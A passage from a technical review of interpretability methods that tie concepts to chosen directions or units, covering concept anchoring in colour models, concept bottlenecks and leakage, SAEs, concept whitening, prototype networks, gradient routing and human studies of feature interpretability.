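The version with repulsion reserves the axis. The anti-subspace term pushes all colours off it, and the anti-anchor term pushes them out of the half of the sphere opposite red. After ablation, the error for red was 0.343, and cyan was unharmed. However, this version also had five dimensions instead of four, two hidden layers of 10 units instead of one of 16, and no labels for vibrant colours. The extra dimension left more room to place cyan off the axis, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repulsion, although the geometry suggests repulsion was the main cause.

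If ablation turned red into a colour chosen at random, the expected error would be one third. The observed 0.343 is close, but the errors of individual random colours have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so one result this close is partly luck. The error also doesn't show what the network produces instead of red, since black, for example, would give an error of exactly one third.

The models in the table were among the best of their 60 runs. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski kept the runs that no other run beat on all three of selectivity, reconstruction and organisation of the space, and then chose the most selective. The full set of runs gives a better idea of what to expect:

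| Intervention | Runs left after the first step | Selectivity of the chosen run | Mean and spread over 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, attraction only | 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Weight ablation, with repulsion | 22 | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

Suppression worked reliably, but ablation depended heavily on the random starting weights, so someone who trained a single network could easily get a much less selective result than the paper's. The ablation score is also a weaker test of the theory because it uses the cube of similarity, while the derivation gives the square. Fraser and Wielopolski observed the cubic relationship and only suggest a reason for it.

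They attribute the variability to normalisation, which sends the remainder in an unpredictable direction. Fraser later reported on Manifund that further experiments had solved the problem by specifying what the deleted concept should turn into. That remedy is sensible, but it replaces red instead of deleting it.

In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vibrant colours to a two-dimensional plane without anchoring red, then suppressed or ablated both dimensions. The model still reproduced black, grey and white, but every bright colour lost most of its hue. Suppression gave an error of 0.18 for pure red, while any shade of grey would give at least 0.22, so the output must have kept some red. Removing the general concept "vibrant" made its members harder to tell apart, as one would expect if a parent concept organised its children. But the plane also contained the differences between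 the hues, so the result doesn't show that a separate parent feature held them in place.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

In 2026, Fraser applied the method to small transformers that learn equations such as "red + blue = purple". The vocabulary has 216 colours, made from six levels each of red, green and blue, and each colour is a single token. The hidden states are 64-dimensional vectors of length 1. The tokens themselves carry no information about colour, so the model can learn how colours are related only from the equations.

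Fraser labels whole equations as containing red without indicating which token is responsible, which is closer to what one could do with text. Pure red again triggers the label only 8% of the time, and similar colours trigger it less often. About 0.12% of the training lines carry the label. Pure red accounts for 31% of these, and the ten reddest colours account for 85%.

Red moved to the chosen axis, and accuracy on the equations stayed within 0.02 of that of unanchored models. The first attempt used only the anchor term, which also pulled all the other colours towards the axis. The loss averaged over every token in a labelled equation, so it pulled on the plus sign, the equals sign and the other colour as strongly as on red. Since the other colour could be any colour, the whole vocabulary moved. By the test from the first section, this doesn't count as gathering related concepts, because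 unrelated ones moved too.

Two changes reduced the problem. One was the anti-subspace term, which pushes all states off the axis. The other was to let the loss concentrate on the token already closest to the anchor. If $d_t$ is one minus the cosine at token $t$, Fraser replaces the average of the $n$ distances with a soft minimum based on a function called mellowmax:

$$-\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{-\omega d_t}\right)$$

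The force on each token is then proportional to $e^{-\omega d_t}$. Suppose an equation has five tokens, with a distance of 0.2 for "red" and 1.0 for each of the others. An ordinary average puts 20% of the force on "red". With $\omega = 5$, its share is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 4e^{-5}} \approx 93\%.$$

The token that is already closest gets the strongest pull, so the choice reinforces itself and could in principle settle on the wrong token. In Fraser's experiments, however, the strongest pull went to whichever of the two colours was red, and the result was as selective as when the loss was given the correct token's position. Only the softest version of the minimum preserved a gradual fall in similarity from red to less red colours in every run.

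Fraser tested these pieces in six experiments with preregistered hypotheses, and reports that several failed. The final experiment checked which parts of the recipe were necessary. The anchor's weight could stay constant, and half the training was enough, but the weight of the anti-subspace term had to change over time. When that weight was constant but added up to the same total, the gradual fall in similarity disappeared. This is consistent with the conflict between the two terms in the autoencoder.

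As of the latest progress report on Manifund, Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or ablate red in a transformer. The experiments therefore show that training can put the concept in a chosen place without much loss of accuracy, but not that the model depends on the concept being there. A network could satisfy the loss with one copy of "red" on the axis and use another copy elsewhere for its calculations.

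### Would the neighbours have gathered anyway?

The unanchored transformers arranged similar colours near each other, although nobody had assigned any colour a place. Fraser trained linear probes to read a colour's red, green and blue values from its token embedding, leaving out one colour at a time, and the probes placed the missing colour close to its true position. The colours formed a recognisable cube, with red next to orange and far from cyan.

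An anchor could produce the same arrangement by rotating the cube. If red lies along some direction $u$ in an unanchored network, some rotation $R$ takes $u$ to the chosen direction $v$. This rotation leaves the similarity of every pair of colours unchanged, because $(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x\cdot y$. The autoencoder's outputs also stay exactly the same if the encoder's last layer applies the rotation and the decoder's first layer undoes it. The separation term doesn't change either, since it depends only on the similarities between colours. Every unanchored solution therefore has a rotated version that works equally well and has red along $v$.

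A colour cube centred on the origin illustrates the effect of such a rotation. Red is at $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ and orange is at $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, so their cosine is $0.5/(0.87 \cdot 0.71) \approx 0.82$. The other cosines with red are 0.33 for yellow, −0.33 for blue and −1 for cyan. Rotation preserves these cosines, so if red moves to the anchor, orange will be close to the anchor and cyan will be opposite it, as if red had pulled related colours towards it. Cyan's position opposite red also helps to explain why ablation erased cyan.

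Rotation may be somewhat more constrained in a transformer. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice, although in theory they should be arbitrary. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Training with Adam might therefore treat a concept on an axis differently from one between axes. But this concerns how the space is oriented, and wouldn't by itself move related concepts closer to red.

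The autoencoder experiments can't settle the question because the paper doesn't compare its anchored networks with one trained without an anchor. Its "baseline" is an anchored network before any intervention. The colour wheel, the paper's clearest picture of organised concepts, doesn't depend on the red anchor. According to *Experiment 2.5*, another of the project's notebooks, the wheel came from the term that confined vibrant colours to a plane. The order of the hues within the plane probably came from the inputs, since orange has nearly the same red, green and blue values as red, and a smooth encoder sends similar inputs to similar places.

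The transformer experiments include an unanchored baseline. Linear probes recover the cube about as well from the anchored models as from the others, although Fraser calls this comparison noisy. The result suggests that the anchor left most of the map intact. The repulsive terms do change the map. A rotation would leave cyan at −1, but repulsion pushes it towards a right angle with red. Repulsion therefore weakens red's links with other colours, which makes red easier to remove but is almost the opposite of gathering concepts around it.

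A direct test would compare the cosines between pairs of colours in anchored and unanchored networks. If the anchor only rotates the representation, the cosine between red and orange will be the same in both. If it gathers related colours around red, that cosine will rise while the cosine between red and blue will not. The test would have to label only pure red, because under the present scheme a rise for orange could come directly from labelling orange as red. A second test could give the label to ten unrelated colours. If the neighbours of those colours also moved towards the anchor, this would show that the anchor can override the structure of the task.

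### From red to deception

Colours are an unusually favourable case. Their similarity is easy to define, and even the labelling errors help, because a colour wrongly labelled "red" is nearly always reddish. Labels for deception would have different errors. If most of the labelled lies came from political arguments, for example, the loss would pull politics towards the anchor along with deception, and more labels from the same source would reinforce the mistake. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that labels in language are subjective and that similarity depends on context, but they hope the method will tolerate noise there too. So far, they have tested it only with noise that is harmless or averages out.

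A hidden state in a language model also has to represent many things at once. The autoencoder's state for pure red only has to represent red, so it can point straight at the anchor, but a language model's state for a lie about protein synthesis must also represent proteins. If a state of length 1 contains 25 equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine with each is only $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The anchor loss then can't fall below 0.8 without weakening the other features. That leaves 96% of the state's squared length outside the anchor's direction, where the model could keep a second representation of the lie.

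Fraser's work contains an example of such duplication. An unanchored transformer learned to mix colours written as names and colours written as hexadecimal codes, but its training equations never contained both. It represented a named colour as a single concept but processed a code one channel at a time. A variant trained on mixed equations could combine names with codes, but still represented them separately. An anchor based on labels for the word "red" might therefore miss the code for red. Anchoring is meant to solve this problem of incomplete coverage, which in language would arise for every paraphrase or translation that the labels didn't cover.

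Reserving space is also practical only for a few concepts. Using one of 64 dimensions for red leaves plenty for other colours, but a model that relies on superposition can't give every feature its own axis. Fraser accepts this limit and proposes anchoring only a handful of concepts that matter for safety.

The proposal also claims that geometry bounds an intervention's side effects in advance. For suppression, this is true of the change to the activation, which is no larger than the activation's cosine with the anchor. But the effect on the output also depends on the rest of the network. Fraser and Wielopolski assume that a small change in the activation produces a proportionally small change in the colour, which is plausible for a decoder with one or two hidden layers. This assumption can fail badly in a language model, as it did when Llama-3.2-1B collapsed after Qin and colleagues removed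 just four units. A useful bound would therefore need a limit on how much the later layers amplify the change.

Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus and once employed Fraser there, recommended the project to a funder but had doubts about moving straight to a concept as abstract as deception, and suggested trying simpler interventions in small language models first. Fraser now plans to anchor a mixing operation instead of a colour, then sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model. In a further experiment, the colour transformer will judge whether an equation is true as well as complete it. If suppression stopped the model from completing equations but not from judging them, that would suggest anchoring can separate the ability to do something from the ability to recognise it. This distinction matters more for deception than for red, because a model that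 could no longer represent lies would also be unable to detect them.

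## What other training methods tie concepts to fixed units or prototypes?

Sparse Concept Anchoring adds a term to the loss that pulls a concept towards a chosen direction. Other methods give each concept its own unit, rotate the network's axes onto concepts, compare inputs with stored examples, or control which weights each training example may change. The last of these, gradient routing, provides the best evidence so far that unlabelled material can collect in a place a researcher has chosen.

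### One unit per labelled concept

A concept bottleneck model splits a classifier into two parts. In a bird classifier, for example, the concept encoder turns a photograph into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". The second part predicts the species from those scores. Each training picture needs a label for every concept as well as for the species.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the model's two parts, an encoder that scores concepts and a second part that makes a prediction from those scores. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a trained encoder. In joint training, both parts learn at once. With all three methods, each concept has a known unit whose score a user can correct. If the encoder gives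 "black wings" a score of 0.2 but the user can see that the wings are black, the user can set the score to 1, and the second part revises its prediction.

However, a strict bottleneck can't use information missing from its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units, whose training is described below, identified 73.31%. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's, with an average AUC of 93.65% compared with 93.90%.

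### When a concept unit carries something else

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of gulls and crows. All of them have wings, so the true value of "has wings" is always 1 and gives no information about the species. But if the unit for this concept outputs 0.91 for gulls and 0.97 for crows, the second part of the model can learn to tell them apart perfectly. The unit detects wings accurately, but its output also carries one bit of information about the species, an effect called leakage.

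Researchers distinguish two forms. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, $Y$ the class and $I$ the mutual information, then task leakage means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept $C_j$ in place of $Y$. Information about other concepts collects at one concept's unit, much as one might want in an anchor. In a bottleneck model this counts as a defect because it makes corrections unpredictable. If a user sets "has wings" to its correct value of 1 for every bird, the model can no longer distinguish gulls from crows, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

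Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, so researchers have proposed other measures. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts, a gap of 50 percentage points in the example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, then compares their scores.

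However, a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concept-task leakage of 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.0982 for a type that represents each concept with a whole vector, and 0.0017 for ECBM. Each figure comes from one training run. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part, as in the hard bottleneck that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, which removes the leak. A more general approach is to penalise any information in the representation beyond the concept. Training the two parts independently also helps, because the second part never receives the decimals during training.

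Espinosa Zarlenga argues that one shouldn't try to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Leakage is benign, on this account, if the representation keeps everything else that is relevant to the class, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a user changes when correcting it. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss:

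$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after every concept unit has been set to its true value, $f$ is the second part and $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error on the class. The second part is therefore trained with correct concepts, and the unlabelled units only need to supply what the concepts leave out. Correcting the concepts hardly helped some of the leaky models when they were trained without this term, but with it their accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected.

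The model with 500 unlabelled units also used the concepts much as the strict bottleneck did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two strict models that differed only in their random seeds shared 4.45, and the overlap was 2.01 when training left out the new term.

This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage. It is weaker evidence that the model is equally interpretable, because most of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts, and nobody knows what the 500 units represent. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions. But a strict bottleneck's predictions depend only on the listed concepts, so its explanations are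 complete even when it gets the species wrong.

In another of these experiments, which is closer to anchoring, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and set them to the true concept values during part of the training. No term in the loss required the neurons to detect the concepts by themselves, but they came to do so with an average AUC of 80.79%. A chosen unit can therefore come to represent a concept simply because the rest of the network has learned to use that unit as the concept's value.

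### Concept units inside an SAE

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels but may miss the ones a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The SAE missed 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists based on its own training images. Only about 19% of its latents scored above average on both interpretability and steerability.

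Their remedy has three steps:

1. Score every latent on both qualities and delete those with the lowest totals, keeping 30,000.
2. Add one unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining latents don't cover.
3. Train only the new units, so that they respond to their concepts, restore what the deletion lost and change the output in the right direction when someone amplifies them.

The second CLIP model that supplies the concept scores for training makes human labels unnecessary.

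Kulkarni and colleagues measured interpretability with two scores: how well a unit's activity across many images matches the best-fitting concept from a list, and how similar the images that activate the unit are to each other. To measure steerability, they set one unit to a high value, fed the result to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and compared its one-word answer with the unit's concept. When they used an image generator instead, they compared its picture with the images that most activate the unit.

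They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the standard SAE. The steerability figure seems to contain a mistake. For one of the three models they steered, the two steerability scores rose by about 7.3% and 6.8%, but the reported average is 14.0%, which is their sum. Using the correct average of 7.0% would reduce the overall steerability gain to about 12.2%.

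Most of the improvement also comes from deleting weak latents. These are the scores for the main LLaVA model:

| Units | Interpretability (match with a concept) | Steerability (all other units at zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete new model | 0.244 | 0.261 |

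The retained latents alone already reach 0.238 and 0.263. These latents are unchanged, and the average rises because Kulkarni and colleagues removed the ones that did worst on the same kinds of test. The added units are easier to interpret than the retained latents but slightly worse at steering. Their main benefit is that a user can ask for a concept and get a unit for it, although the method does not encourage related latents to gather around that unit.

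### Rotated axes and learned examples

Concept whitening assigns concepts to axes instead of adding units. It replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier. If $z$ is an activation vector, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the data, the layer computes

$$z' = Q^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the activations, so every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. Training alternates between the usual classification task and adjusting the rotation matrix $Q$ so that example pictures of each concept score highly on that concept's axis.

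As with the colour cube, rotation alone can't bring related concepts together. Whitening does change how similar the activations are, but it works against keeping related concepts together. Their axes must be 90 degrees apart, so the more closely two concepts are related, the less accurately their axes can represent them. If the activations perfectly represent two concepts with a correlation of 0.4, the concepts' directions in the whitened space are about 66 degrees apart. The best compromise puts each axis about 12 degrees from its concept, which still gives a correlation of 0.98 between axis and concept. If the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, each axis is 32 degrees from its concept and the correlation between them falls to 0.85.

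Prototype networks do build gathering into the loss. ProtoPNet, the best-known example, divides an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and compares it with a fixed number of prototypes for each class. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the nearest patch, the similarity is

$$s = \ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score for every class. Suppose a photograph has patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 1 from two cardinal prototypes, and 4 and 1 from two jay prototypes. With weights of 1, the cardinal scores $2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09$ and the jay scores $0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91$.

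During training, one term in the loss pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The network then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of that class, so a user can look at it. The method requires only class labels, and the network learns which part, such as a beak or a wing, each prototype shows. But the loss groups patches by class rather than by how related their features are. If two species of gull have the same wings, the second term still pushes their wing patches apart.

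### Letting chosen data update only chosen units

During training, backpropagation works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signals in this calculation by masks that depend on the training example. If $L$ is the loss and unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the modified signal is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

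A mask value $\alpha_{vu}$ of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, and 0 blocks it. The network computes its outputs as usual, so the masks affect only what it learns from each example.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder trained on the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

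Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the tokens whose output directions were most similar to that coordinate were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento". They had not routed any of these other names. Adding a number to the coordinate also steered the model towards writing about California.

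This result closely resembles related concepts gathering around an anchor, but it needs the same comparison with an ordinary model. "Oregon" probably lies near "California" even without routing, just as orange lies near red without an anchor.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose a mechanism they call absorption, in which a region trained on some examples of a topic develops features that are useful for the topic in general. These features then help predict related unlabelled text. The lower error on that text leaves less training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features. This mechanism is unrelated to the absorption that silences parent latents in SAEs.

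In a toy model of this mechanism, two units, $a$ and $b$, start at 0, and their sum should be 1 for any text about viruses. Each update is proportional to the remaining error. Labelled text updates only $a$, the reserved unit, and unlabelled text updates both equally. If half the text has labels, $a$ gets two updates for every one that $b$ gets, so training ends with $a = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $b = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Deleting $a$ then removes two thirds of what the model learned about viruses. If one instead filtered out the labelled text before training, the sum would still reach 1, because the model would learn everything from the unlabelled half.

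For this to work, the reserved unit must be active on unlabelled text, because if $a$ were switched off there, $b$ would have to learn the whole answer. This fits what Cloud and colleagues found with DEMix, an older method that sends each type of data through its own module. Removing DEMix's module failed to remove the topic when some of the labels were missing, whereas gradient routing removed it better than filtering did. The comparison used a small model (28 million parameters), and routing made it worse at predicting other text.

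In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million parameters to test whether absorption extends beyond the labelled words. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the model in general, increasing the loss by about 1.9 on ordinary web text and about 1.7 on virology text. After some retraining on web text and two virology examples, the remaining increase was 0.032 on web text and 0.182 on virology text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the neurons had evidently learned about virology beyond those words.

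### Later work on gradient routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, block updates to the weights instead of signals in the activations. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. To measure how much Spanish the rest of the model learned, they compared it with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% as many. They call this ratio leakage, which is unrelated to leakage in concept bottlenecks. It was lower in larger models, but they only tested models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

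Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by running text through a trained model without any masks. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of an update may not show what the model learns from it. They had also trained this model with perfect labels.

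A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. This suggests that deleting the region removed the knowledge instead of hiding it. Performance dropped about as much as it would with 5% or 6% less training compute.

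In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, switching off a module had about the same effect as never training on its subject. With labels on only half the data, routing suppressed the unwanted subjects much better than filtering. The model trained on filtered data predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the routed model. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say they have not tested this directly.

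Routing also works in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives a model two removable sets of extra weights. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, the method blocks the update to one set and doubles the update to the other, so the total learning signal stays the same. In the toy model, doubling the labelled updates to $a$ would reduce $b$'s share from a third to a quarter.

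The experiments with missing labels show convincingly that a chosen region can absorb unlabelled examples, because they include a proper comparison with filtering. But when labels are missing at random, the unlabelled examples are of the same kind as the labelled ones, so the Spanish results show only that one concept collects in its assigned region. The virology experiment is better evidence that related concepts gather around an anchor, since the effect extended to words that had not been routed. Even there, the anchor was a region of several hundred neurons, and nothing suggests that any single neuron was central.

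### Hubs built into the wiring

Wang and Wang (2023), in *A Versatile Hub Model For Efficient Information Propagation And Feature Selection*, build wiring hubs into a network by design. They use an echo state network, in which a large layer of randomly connected neurons feeds back into itself and only the output weights ever change. They begin with dense connections and prune them at random. The chance of losing the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

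$$\lambda_{dc}\,d_{ij}^2 + \lambda_{nc}\,(i+j)^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between randomly assigned positions in three-dimensional space and the two $\lambda$s are weights, both 0.5 in their experiments. Neurons with low numbers or central positions keep more connections and become hubs. The input enters through the 10% of neurons with the most connections.

With 1,000 neurons and 1,200 training steps, the network with hubs predicted a chaotic time series with 57% less error than one without hubs. The ordinary network gradually caught up as the training data increased. Sending the input to random neurons instead of the hubs kept much of the advantage, so the wiring itself must help. However, the output relied more on neurons with few connections, which suggests that the hubs spread information that other neurons then turn into useful features. The hubs are in place before the network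 sees any data, and none of them is tied to a concept.

The methods differ in how much they decide in advance:

| Method | Labels needed | What is fixed | What is free to organise itself | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every concept in every example | One unit per concept | How the concepts combine to predict the class | Leakage, or low accuracy if concepts are missing |
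| Concept whitening | Example pictures of each concept | One axis per concept | The remaining axes | Closely related concepts can't both match their axes |
| ProtoPNet | Classes only | Number of prototypes per class | What each prototype shows | Similar parts of different classes move apart |
| Gradient routing | Some examples of the topic | The region those examples may update | Features in the region, and what else it absorbs | Worse general performance; overlapping abilities are hard to separate |
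| Concept bottleneck SAE | A list of concept names | One unit per missing concept | Latents found by the original SAE | Added units steer less well than the retained latents |
| Built-in hubs | None for concepts | Connections between neurons | Activity and output weights | Hubs have no assigned meaning |

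## Are features organised around anchors easier to interpret?

People find the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much easier to interpret than neurons. However, the studies that established this did not vary anchoring, so they can't show whether tying a feature to a fixed place also helps. Experiments also suggest that image classifiers often don't rely on the units that are easiest to describe.

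### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A feature can be easy to interpret in at least four senses:

| What one wants | How to test it | Units tested this way |
|---|---|---|
| A person can predict when the unit is active | Show examples, then ask about new inputs | Neurons, SAE latents |
| A person can predict the unit's effect on the output | Explain the unit, then ask which outputs it promotes | Neurons, SAE latents (with a language model in place of the person) |
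| An intervention affects only its target | Suppress the unit and test other abilities | The anchored direction for red, the neurons routed to virology |
| The explanation is short | Check how well a brief rule predicts the activations | A few SAE latents |

A unit can score well on one measure of interpretability and badly on another. The leaky "has wings" unit has a short explanation that correctly predicts when it is active, but the explanation doesn't mention that the model uses the unit to distinguish gulls from crows.

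Short explanations also tend to leave things out. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters in base64 strings, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A simple test for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the latent for letters. They think this is mostly because the test is too broad. For example, it also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

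Describing a layer by its latents instead of its neurons can shorten each explanation but lengthen the full list. One neuron in the same language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If all 512 neurons needed four phrases each, describing the layer would take 2,048 phrases, half as many as describing 4,096 latents with one phrase each.

An anchored direction starts with a short explanation because the researcher chose its label before training. Someone still has to check that the direction fits the label. Other explanations may fit too, since both codes for the film ratings were easy to read.

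### What human ratings show

Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team score latents and neurons from a one-layer language model without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals and drew examples from all of them, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if the rater sees just its strongest responses. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the output tokens that the unit promotes.

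The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They left out 460 of the 4,096 latents (11%) because these fired extremely rarely or never, but that is too few to explain the gap.

Anthropic's model Claude also wrote explanations and used them to judge whether a unit promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations achieved about half of the possible improvement for latents and about a sixth for neurons. A one-layer model is a favourable setting because no layer comes after the MLP to change a latent's effect. In a larger model, the same kinds of information hardly helped to distinguish similar features, such as the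 two for "green".

Some of a latent's interpretability comes from the text rather than the model. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on it, many of the new latents responded to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. The researchers couldn't find sensible explanations for the others, so training the language model must have contributed to interpretability too. But a high interpretability score doesn't by itself show that the model learned a concept.

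Later studies used more raters or different ones. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated latents from 81 SAEs blind, and the three types of SAE scored similarly. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors together inspected 30 random latents from each SAE. They looked only at the 20 examples that activated each latent most strongly, so they may have missed other meanings at lower activations, and they warn of likely errors in both directions. To reduce bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students with no specialised knowledge. The students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was interpretable, which records whether they thought they understood it but doesn't test their understanding.

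### When examples mislead people

A better test is to ask people to predict what a unit will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 174 participants saw artificial images designed to activate a unit strongly. They then saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. A newer way of generating the artificial images helped them choose correctly more often.

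In another version of this task, people see two different photographs and choose the one that activates the unit strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can do this partly by elimination. They replaced the examples of strong activation with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. An earlier study had ranked the first model as more interpretable because participants scored 83% on it and 80% on the second. The first model's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the second's is about 26 points above, so the order reverses.

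Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without alternatives to eliminate. Participants saw one artificial image and nine photographs that activate an SAE latent, with heat maps showing where it fires. In one task they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to fire. In the other they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, 377 participants had given about 13,400 responses on six vision models:

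| Model | Training | Accuracy of clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | **86.0** | **0.519** | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | **3.68** |

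Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they clicked least accurately for it and agreed least about what its latents represent. Examples can evidently give people a false sense of understanding. The same could happen with prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, which also use examples as explanations. A patch from a photograph of a cardinal shows a colour, a texture and the shape of a beak, and a user who sees only the patch can't tell which of these the network is matching.

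The scale for clicks needs some care. If a fraction $p_\mu$ of the pixels lie below the heat map's average, and a fraction $p$ lie below the clicked pixel, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table shows this score multiplied by 100. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, which equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below average. If a latent fires in one small area, perhaps 70% of the pixels are below average, and random clicks would score 0.40. Scores are therefore slightly too low for latents whose activity is concentrated in small areas. Models with such latents still scored higher, so this bias can't explain that result.

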